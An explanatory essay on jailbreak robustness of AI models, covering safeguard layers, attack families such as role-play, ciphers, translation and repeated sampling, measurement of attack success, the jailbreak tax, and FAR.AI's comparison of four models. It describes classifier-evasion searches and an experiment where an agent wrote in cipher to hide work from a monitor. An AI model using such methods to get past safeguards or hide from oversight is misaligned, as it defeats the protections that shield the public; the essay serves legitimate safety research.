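# Can AI models be made robust against jailbreaks, and can the defences spread across the industry?

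## What a jailbreak is, and the argument from models that resist

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The companies that build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them to help with almost any task but refuse a small set of dangerous requests, such as for instructions to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. When chatbots first became popular, jailbreaking took little skill. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the example of the "Do Anything Now" prompt, text that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

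That prompt was a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Many jailbreaks achieve much less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that were very unlikely to do harm anyway, narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Testers also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, sets the threshold at three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while the bug bounty in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) required detailed answers to all ten questions on a list.

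In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, of which two withstood every attack it tried and two did not. It concluded that weak security is now a matter of choice across the industry. Judging that conclusion requires some understanding of the safeguards between a request and an answer.

### Where safeguards can act

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. The provider's software combines each user message with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model treats as more authoritative than the user's), the earlier turns of the conversation, and anything that tools such as a search engine have returned. The model converts all this into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces a fragment of text,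 and the model repeats the process with that fragment added to its input. Many current models write out their reasoning, which the provider can keep hidden, before they write the answer. The provider's servers send the answer to the user and may keep a log of the exchange under the user's account.

A developer can intervene at each of these points, and also earlier, during training. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase specific knowledge afterwards. Both methods have limits, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the material that could help a weapon-maker also helps a vaccine researcher, a model can piece together a dangerous capability from harmless parts, and a little further training can restore what a developer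 has erased. Developers therefore rely more on training the model to refuse, by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for responses that follow their rules. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full technical report, also recommends training the model to rank its developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot simply redefine its role or switch its rules off.

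A learned refusal is vulnerable because it is part of the model the attacker is trying to persuade. So providers add classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and estimate whether they are harmful. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer, and may catch a harmful one even if the request looked innocent. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the process for the company's flagship model at its June release. Classifiers check the text as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, a warning pauses the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the whole conversation. If the reviewer judges the text disallowed, the user never receives it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 the same month, it instead sent requests flagged by its classifiers to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified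 the user.

An outside attacker normally cannot see a model's reasoning or activations, which come between its input and output. A monitor that reads the hidden reasoning can detect that the model is preparing a harmful answer, even when the attacker has asked for that answer in code or in another language. Timm and colleagues point out that the reasoning does not have to follow the user's instructions about style, so it may stay in plain words when the answer does not. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations rather than text. Timm and colleagues expect probes to be harder to fool than text filters in many cases, because they draw on the model's own processing of what it is writing, though a developer still has to calibrate and validate them.

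The last group of safeguards works at the level of the account. A single question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix the flaw, and a month of questions makes it easier to tell which. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across conversations for this reason, and Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Providers can also give different customers different safeguards. Anthropic offers one underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations as Mythos 5. So when people say that a model resisted an attack, they usually mean the model together with its provider's safeguards.

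Engineers call the combination defence in depth, meaning that an attack must get past several imperfect safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their own systems this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends the idea from single answers to the series of steps that must usually succeed before serious harm occurs. An attacker who gets past the safeguards at one step may still be stopped at the next.

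Nearly all of this depends on the provider controlling the computers that run the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then run or alter them. Users can leave out the classifiers, change how the model generates text, or retrain it, and no provider monitors their use. The only protection left is whatever the developer built into the parameters.

### Which misuse developers guard against, and what attackers try

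Developers concentrate their jailbreak defences on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats (CBRNE) and on cyberattacks, because a model's help there could contribute to harm on a very large scale. The Frontier Model Forum names weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure as the main misuse concerns. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it treats GPT-5.6 as High both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested that model before release with the biological content filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* rates the model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, which gives some idea of what the filters block.

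There is demand for such help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work.

These domains are awkward because they are dual use, meaning the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. A model that can predict how a genetic change affects the shell of a harmless virus is useful for gene therapy, but the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. The overlap is wider in computer security, where defenders look for software flaws just as attackers do. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four bands, which are prohibited uses such as building ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. For Fable 5, it intends to block the first two bands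 and a large part of the third, which it calls a safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, a jailbreak is less likely to reach anything dangerous, but some harmless requests are also blocked, which is called over-refusal.

Many attacks use social engineering, in which the attacker tries to persuade the model by inventing a role for it to play, claiming an authority, or keeping up the pressure over several turns. Others disguise the request with codes, translation, odd spelling or words placed inside images, or bury it in a very long input. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports in the episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that social engineering makes up most of the core techniques, and that scrambled or disguised text adds only marginal gains. Attackers can also use a program to search through many variants. An attack is static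 if the attacker decides on it in advance, and adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the target's replies or to how the defence works. Patient adaptive search takes a lot of effort, but it can succeed where a fixed list of tricks has stopped working.

### The argument in four premises

FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, and that the leading companies' work gives every other developer "a proven path to the same level of protection".

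There is a modest way to take this. A company whose model falls to familiar tricks could have stopped them with familiar defences, and it has not done so. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the comparison, needs nothing more, because the Standard is a floor; FAR.AI says plainly that a model which clears it may still be insecure. But "the same level of protection" for "every other developer" is a much larger claim, and it is the one a government would want to rely on if it meant to require strong safeguards from everybody. FAR.AI does not lay the larger claim out step by step. To reach companies and models outside the comparison, it needs something like this:

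1. Some deployed models resist serious attempts to jailbreak them.
2. They do so because of identifiable defences, and not because the attacks were weak or the models refuse everything nearby.
3. Other developers can obtain those defences and would gain similarly.
4. The tested models resemble the rest of the field in the respects that matter.

Therefore, robust security is achievable across the industry.

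A single resistant model would refute the claim that no model can resist jailbreaks, but premises 2 to 4 are needed to show that other companies can build one too. If one of those premises fails, the conclusion could still be true, since other developers might find their own defences, but the resistant models would no longer be the reason to believe it.

In Premise 1, "resist" has to mean making jailbreaks slow and expensive, which is also the aim Anthropic states for Fable 5, rather than preventing them all. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. CNAS gives a reason: a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden from examples and never learns it perfectly, though good defences can make the gaps hard to find. Even Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote with Rich Barton-Cooper five days after the leaderboard appeared that the safeguards of frontier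 models "are not robust". Their statement is consistent with the leaderboard's only if "resist" has this weaker meaning. One successful jailbreak therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it would be false if attackers with realistic budgets, free to adapt as they went, kept finding reusable methods against the same models. FAR.AI's test cannot rule this out, because Timm and colleagues used only static attacks. They put off adaptive attacks as too expensive to run at that scale, while noting that these can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

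Even if the resistance is genuine, it may not come from a defence that others could identify and copy. The most obvious other explanation is over-refusal. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8. A failed attack on such a system shows little about whether it can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Resistance may also come with general ability. OpenAI says that training its models to reason before answering also helps them withstand attempts to get round safety rules. If that accounts for most of the effect, a company with a weaker model can't simply add the same protection. Researchers could test these explanations by removing one safeguard at a time and repeating the attack, but outsiders can seldom do this because they only have access to the whole system. OpenAI does publish one jailbreak evaluation of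 GPT-5.6 without its full set of production safeguards, which at least isolates a layer. Premise 2 would fail if such experiments showed that the named defences contribute little, or if the resistance disappeared once the model had to answer harmless questions on the same subjects.

Premise 3 treats getting hold of a defence and benefiting from it as the same thing, but a developer can do the first without the second. Companies have publicly described their main methods, but a description does not include the training data, the record of past attacks or the staff who know what went wrong last time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to what appears to be more than a year of testing and repair. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers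 to exchange jailbreak data and defensive methods routinely, through a channel that the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged for its members, which suggests that the exchange is not working well now. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a developer that adopted the published defences with reasonable effort and still had a model that was easy to break. A company that could afford the safeguards but decided against them because they cost money or annoy customers would not count, since that is the choice FAR.AI is talking about.

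Premise 4 is the step from the tested models to everyone else's. The tested models were all closed ones that large companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI) host on their own terms, and FAR.AI attacked them through plain chat, not while they were running as agents with tools. The premise fails wherever a developer or product lacks something the defences need, such as control of the servers or enough money and skilled people to keep repairing the system. It can also fail for other subjects. Timm and colleagues chose CBRNE and cyber partly because developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and hacking, and they reason that safeguards which are weak there are probably weak elsewhere too. But strong safeguards in those areas don't show that a model is well protected in others. A model that resists requests about nerve agents may have had far less protection against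 fraud, for example, which Anthropic places outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

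## What it means for a model to be robust

A model can be robust in one sense but not in another. A developer who calls a model robust may mean that no jailbreak for it exists, that nobody has found one, that finding one takes more effort or money than a given attacker will spend, or that a jailbreak does little harm once somebody has it.

Testing can only show that certain people looked for jailbreaks and found none, because nobody can try every possible input. The result depends as much on the testers as on the model. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Participants in a bug bounty sent it 569,000 queries, and none of them found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the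 bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system. They needed automated tools and a lot of effort, so the system may still be too hard for most attackers to break.

How much effort a jailbreak must take to deter an attacker depends on the attacker. A hundred hours of skilled work would put off a bored teenager, but a state weapons programme could easily spare the staff. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the flaw.

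The harm a jailbreak can do depends on the model's expertise as well as its robustness. A model with no knowledge of virology gives an attacker little help with viruses, even if it is easy to jailbreak. An attacker might need weeks to jailbreak a model with real expertise, but could then get answers to every question.

### What the common measures leave out

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If a tester sends n requests and allows up to K tries at each, the rate is the number of requests with at least one success, divided by n. This definition leaves open who judges success and how large K is.

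*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed how much both choices matter. The researchers ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three small open-weight models and scored the answers with three automatic judges. The crudest judge counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the crudest judge, 94 according to the classifier and 4 according to the language model. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

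The crude judge is plainly too generous here, but the other two don't differ in any consistent direction. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37% with the language model. The number of tries matters too. On one model, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat the layered fiction by 64% to 32% when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the fiction got one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five answers, the fiction won by 66% to 16%. (They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

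Human checking gives some idea of how wrong an automatic judge can be. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two such judges to score the same set of answers. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a blind audit, a human agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

Some testers count universal jailbreaks instead. Anthropic explained in 2025 that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at most steps of a long process and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is not much use to them. The count depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In its 2026 tests, Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Its older classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities, but only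 four of those attacks got answers to all eight questions at that level. The three-quarters threshold that Timm and colleagues use excludes an attack that works on 70% of the requests in every domain, as well as one that supplies the single step an expert was missing.

The hours of expert work needed to find a first universal jailbreak are an easy measure to understand. Against Anthropic's older classifiers, the four attacks that got the model to answer every question took an average of 27 hours each to find. Against a newer classifier that reads each answer together with the request, attackers found only one such attack, which took 100 hours. But these are the attackers' own estimates, and the 100 hours is a single result that another person with better tools might have halved. The total hours spent by all participants are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's first bug bounty ran to more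 than 3,000 hours, which could mean that three people worked for a thousand hours each or that a thousand people gave up after three hours.

Anthropic corrects for the amount of testing by dividing the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found by the number of queries. The older classifiers had 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand, and the newer one had 2 in 226,000, or 0.009 per thousand. The newer rate is about half the older one, but the difference could be due to chance. If both systems were equally easy to break, the newer one would have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about one time in four. The two-stage system from the bounty described above has almost the same rate as the newer classifier, yet attackers needed less time to find each of its vulnerabilities. The rate also falls when testers send many careless queries, even though the system is no safer.

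Measuring robustness in dollars is useful because an attacker might budget that way. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume that the attacker already has the researchers' toolkit and combines known tricks at random, and a different search method would have a different cost. They found no universal jailbreaks for two other models, so they could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost for those.

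### Trying again

Most attackers can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over 50 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and one that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs 69 tries at 1% per try, and would need about 78,000 at the rate of two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. A program could easily send that many queries, but a provider that watches its accounts ought to notice them.

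Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to jailbreak a model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. With one try each, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries each, the language-model judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at 42%. The judge that looks for refusal phrases put it at 100%, partly because some of the answers were gibberish. More tries also create more chances for a judge to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers.

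In practice, however, p, the chance that a try succeeds, varies between requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of single tries. If every request has the same 1% chance, 50 tries will break about 39% of the requests. If instead one request in ten has a 10% chance and the others have none, the single-try rate is still 1%, but 50 tries will break only about 10% of the requests, and more tries can't raise that share above 10%.

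So the growth of the risk depends on how the chances are spread across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that spread from 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests, and used it to predict the share that would break within 1,000 tries. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, the predictions missed by 1.7 percentage points on average. Predictions from applying the simple formula to each request separately missed by 12 points and were never too high, because a request that survives all 100 tries gets an estimated p of zero and the formula treats it as unbreakable.

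In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a very small chance of breaking. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken. Because α differs between attacks, the attack that works best on the first try may not work best after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals was less successful on the first try than an attack written by a specially trained model, but more successful by the fifteenth.

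Biroli disputes that α stays fixed as the number of tries grows. In Biroli's account, each request has its own barrier, and each random variation of the request adds another, shared by all answers to that variation. Asking for many answers to one variation therefore brings diminishing returns. On two small open-weight models, this account predicted the results of 10,000 tries from 100 variations per request more accurately than the method of Feng and colleagues. Under the stricter judging rules, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 tries. This method may never work on them, but 10,000 failures in a row are also compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 3,300 per try.

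Both models describe an attacker who keeps trying without learning from refusals. Neither formula applies to a determined person attacking a hosted model, because someone who learns from each refusal will make better attempts later, and a provider that closes suspicious accounts will limit the number of attempts.

### Robustness and the refusal of harmless requests

A robustness figure means little without the rate at which the same system refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and no amount of expert time or money will produce a universal jailbreak for it, but it is useless. Any developer can make a system harder to jailbreak by setting its classifiers to block more, but the system will then refuse more harmless requests too.

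*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening in biological design, tested models on plain requests with no jailbreak attached. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4%, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. But Sonnet 5 also refused 37.6% of the harmless items, compared with 6.6% for Opus 4.8. A table that listed only the toxins would put Sonnet 5 slightly ahead, though a biologist would much prefer to work with Opus 4.8.

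Resistance to attack and refusal rate have to be measured on the same system. The best-known result of Anthropic's 2025 work is that more than 3,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, but the prototype classifiers in that test had what the company called "substantially elevated refusal rates". A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic, but Anthropic tested that one with automated attacks. In 2026 Anthropic reported both measurements for one system, which blocked 0.05% of real traffic and went through 1,700 hours of attacks by people. When it compared the older and newer classifiers, it also set both to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of user conversations, so that neither could score better just by refusing more.

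A low rate of mistaken refusals across all traffic can hide a high rate for the people most affected, because most users never ask about pathogens. If 1% of requests concerned biology and every mistaken refusal fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system blocked 5% of biology requests. Harmless requests close to the forbidden subject are a much harder test, and a developer that chooses a wide safety margin will mistakenly refuse more of them.

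### Does a jailbroken model still answer well?

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a wrong answer. A request hidden in code may confuse the model as well as its safeguards, and a model playing an elaborate role may lose track of the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of accuracy in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Let B be the share of questions that a model answers correctly when it has not been trained to refuse, and let J be the share that the protected model answers correctly after a jailbreak, counting only questions that it doesn't refuse. The jailbreak tax is (B − J)/B, the fraction of the original accuracy that the attacker loses.

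This is hard to measure on questions about weapons, because few people can mark the answers and outsiders rarely have an unprotected model for comparison. The group, based mainly at ETH Zurich, instead made models refuse harmless biology and maths questions with known answers. They did this by instructing the models to refuse, training them further, or rewording maths problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs. They then applied eight known attacks.

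Attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Other attacks caused almost no loss, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. If that had held for later models, developers could have hoped that jailbreaks would continue to make the answers less accurate.

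*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic researchers published in May, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The researchers ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and with its reasoning set to maximum effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including bug bounty participants and testers at the British and American government institutes. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and the rest use methods such as role-play or text that imitates an instruction.

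The multiple-choice questions came from five sets that test scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. For each combination of model, jailbreak and question set, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after jailbreaking, averaged over all 28 attacks, for three of the six configurations.

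| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Virology (VCT, text only) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
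| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points, mostly on the cloning questions. It lost about 3 points on the other four sets. Even when jailbroken, Opus scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may well do better by jailbreaking a stronger model than by using a weaker one that answers freely.

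Much of the improvement comes from being better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy closely followed whether the model had decoded the question properly, and that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Reasoning was impaired more than recall. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions, where working through the problem helps most, and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, where it hardly helps. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

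Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement with the 2025 study. A language model that repeatedly rewrites a prompt can damage the question, whereas the 28 newer jailbreaks all apply a fixed template. The newer study also somewhat favours the attacker, because a person without the answer key wouldn't know which of the ten prompting methods had worked best. It covers only Claude models, and it assumes that performance losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests.

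Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their low jailbreak tax doesn't immediately help an attacker. But one of them, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can. It is an automated search for text that the classifiers misjudge, and it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier on three protected models. Each of those models lost less than 5% of its accuracy, and versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

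Longer tasks may be an exception for now. In a preliminary test, the same researchers had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. The agent had to write in cipher to hide its work from a monitor, and it kept slipping back into plain text, so the test measured the effect of old jailbreaks adapted clumsily to agents. A jailbreak designed for agents might reduce the score much less.

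## What the comparison of four leading models found

FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against the flagship models of four companies. Hundreds of the attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are strong evidence of a real difference between the models. The dollar figures in FAR.AI's headline are weaker evidence, and the figure for the two resistant models mostly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did.

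### How the test worked

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums where people trade jailbreaks, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request itself, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a made-up document. Another 21 are additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. A further 17 change the form of the text, by encoding it or turning it into an image, and the other 6 are follow-up messages sent after the first answer. The researchers adapted most of the techniques instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

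An attack combines one core strategy with any selection of additions, at most one change of form, and sometimes a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The tester had to spread the 500 roughly evenly over the core strategies and did not tailor them to any model or domain. All 1,500 attacks were static, so any follow-up was the same whatever the model had answered.

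The researchers used these attacks to try to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical details that would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote most of the requests, and two outside experts reviewed each of the technical ones. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial uses.

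An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it scored high enough on three automatic ratings. It needed at least 0.75 out of 1 for how fully it complied, the same for whether it addressed what the attacker had asked, and at least 0.5 for how much it contained of a checklist of harmful content written for that request. One reason for such a strict test is that OpenAI trains its models to give a safe partial answer where an older model would have refused. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that a request for help with explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. A test that only checked for refusals would count that as a jailbreak.

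Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million queries, so FAR.AI filtered the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and dropped it for that model and domain unless it succeeded on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and again kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it tried those on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

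### Results by model and domain

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the 500 the expert chose were universal in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. Someone drawing random combinations would therefore need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. With the expert's list, one or two tries would usually be enough for either model.

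The random jailbreaks tended to work in a single domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. The expert and random search had most success in the same domains, and their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

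The expert's 500 attacks are also the best evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ from the other two models. None of the attacks worked on either one, whereas about 23 would have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol if it had let through a tenth as many as Gemini did. Two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had tested the two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for those either, so the result doesn't depend on a single release from each company.

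FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but it found them for Grok and Gemini in every other domain tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested", but the full report contradicts this. The $58 is the average cost of jailbreaks that may each work in only one domain, and none of them was universal in biology.

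A side experiment may help explain the biology result. The researchers sent each model all 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system rejected a request before the model began to answer. The table averages the rejection rates for the technical and the openly malicious requests.

| Plain requests blocked before the model answered | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
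|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four systems blocked most requests this early. The chemistry results show that robustness doesn't depend only on the input filter. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests early and still had no universal jailbreak, so its training or its later filters must have stopped the attacks. Grok blocked more than a third of the plain chemistry requests early but was still easy to jailbreak.

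Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in every domain, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would have behaved without the filter. FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so the test also can't show how much of the resistance is over-refusal. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how to ferment sake, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. A later index, in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also scores whether models answer harmless requests.

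Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests at least once in ten tries, and seven of those 15 were about radiological and nuclear threats. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmful answers to one request each, and Fable 5 to none. All 17 were technical requests, and no model answered any request that openly stated a harmful purpose. With a jailbreak, though, those requests were hardly more difficult to get answered than technical ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

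FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the model before Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on the older model and none were on the newer one, a difference too large to be due to chance. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them on it overall. SpaceXAI evidently improved its protection against biological misuse between the two versions but did not extend the improvement to chemistry or explosives. This gives a little support to FAR.AI's view that companies choose where to be secure, but only a little, because ten attacks out of 500 means that Grok 4.3 was already fairly resistant in biology.

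### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI's headline costs, 58 dollars for Grok and 278 for Gemini, are simple averages. They divide what the researchers spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying back, the random search cost about 3,700 dollars for Grok and 5,000 for Gemini. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore give a second estimate, the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak in one domain. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is:

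cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × R

The first term, c, is the average price of one query, which depends on how much text goes in and out and on what the provider charges.

The bracket is the average number of queries used on each candidate attack. The attacker first screens a candidate on K₁ = 8 requests and drops it unless it succeeds on at least half. A share s of the candidates passes, and the attacker tests each of those on K₂ = 103 requests in total. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of requests for which the test would wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 75% at most 5% of the time, and would accept one with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time.

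The attacker expects to go through V / W candidates before one passes both tests. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the sum, over the whole pool, of each candidate's chance of passing the screen multiplied by its chance of passing the full test. If there are 1,000 candidates and W is 50, the attacker needs about 20. Before calculating the chance of passing the full test, the researchers adjust each candidate's measured success rate so that borderline attacks count for less. They treat rates of 50% or less as 0% and rates of 90% or more as 100%. After this adjustment, an attack with a measured rate of 70% has a 1 or 2% chance of passing the full test, while one with a rate of 80% has about a 97% chance.

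R corrects for jailbreaks that resemble each other. The researchers measure the similarity of two attacks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every attack uses. If all the successful attacks are different, R is 1. If there are only two successful attacks, and they are equally strong and use identical techniques, R is 2 and the estimated cost doubles.

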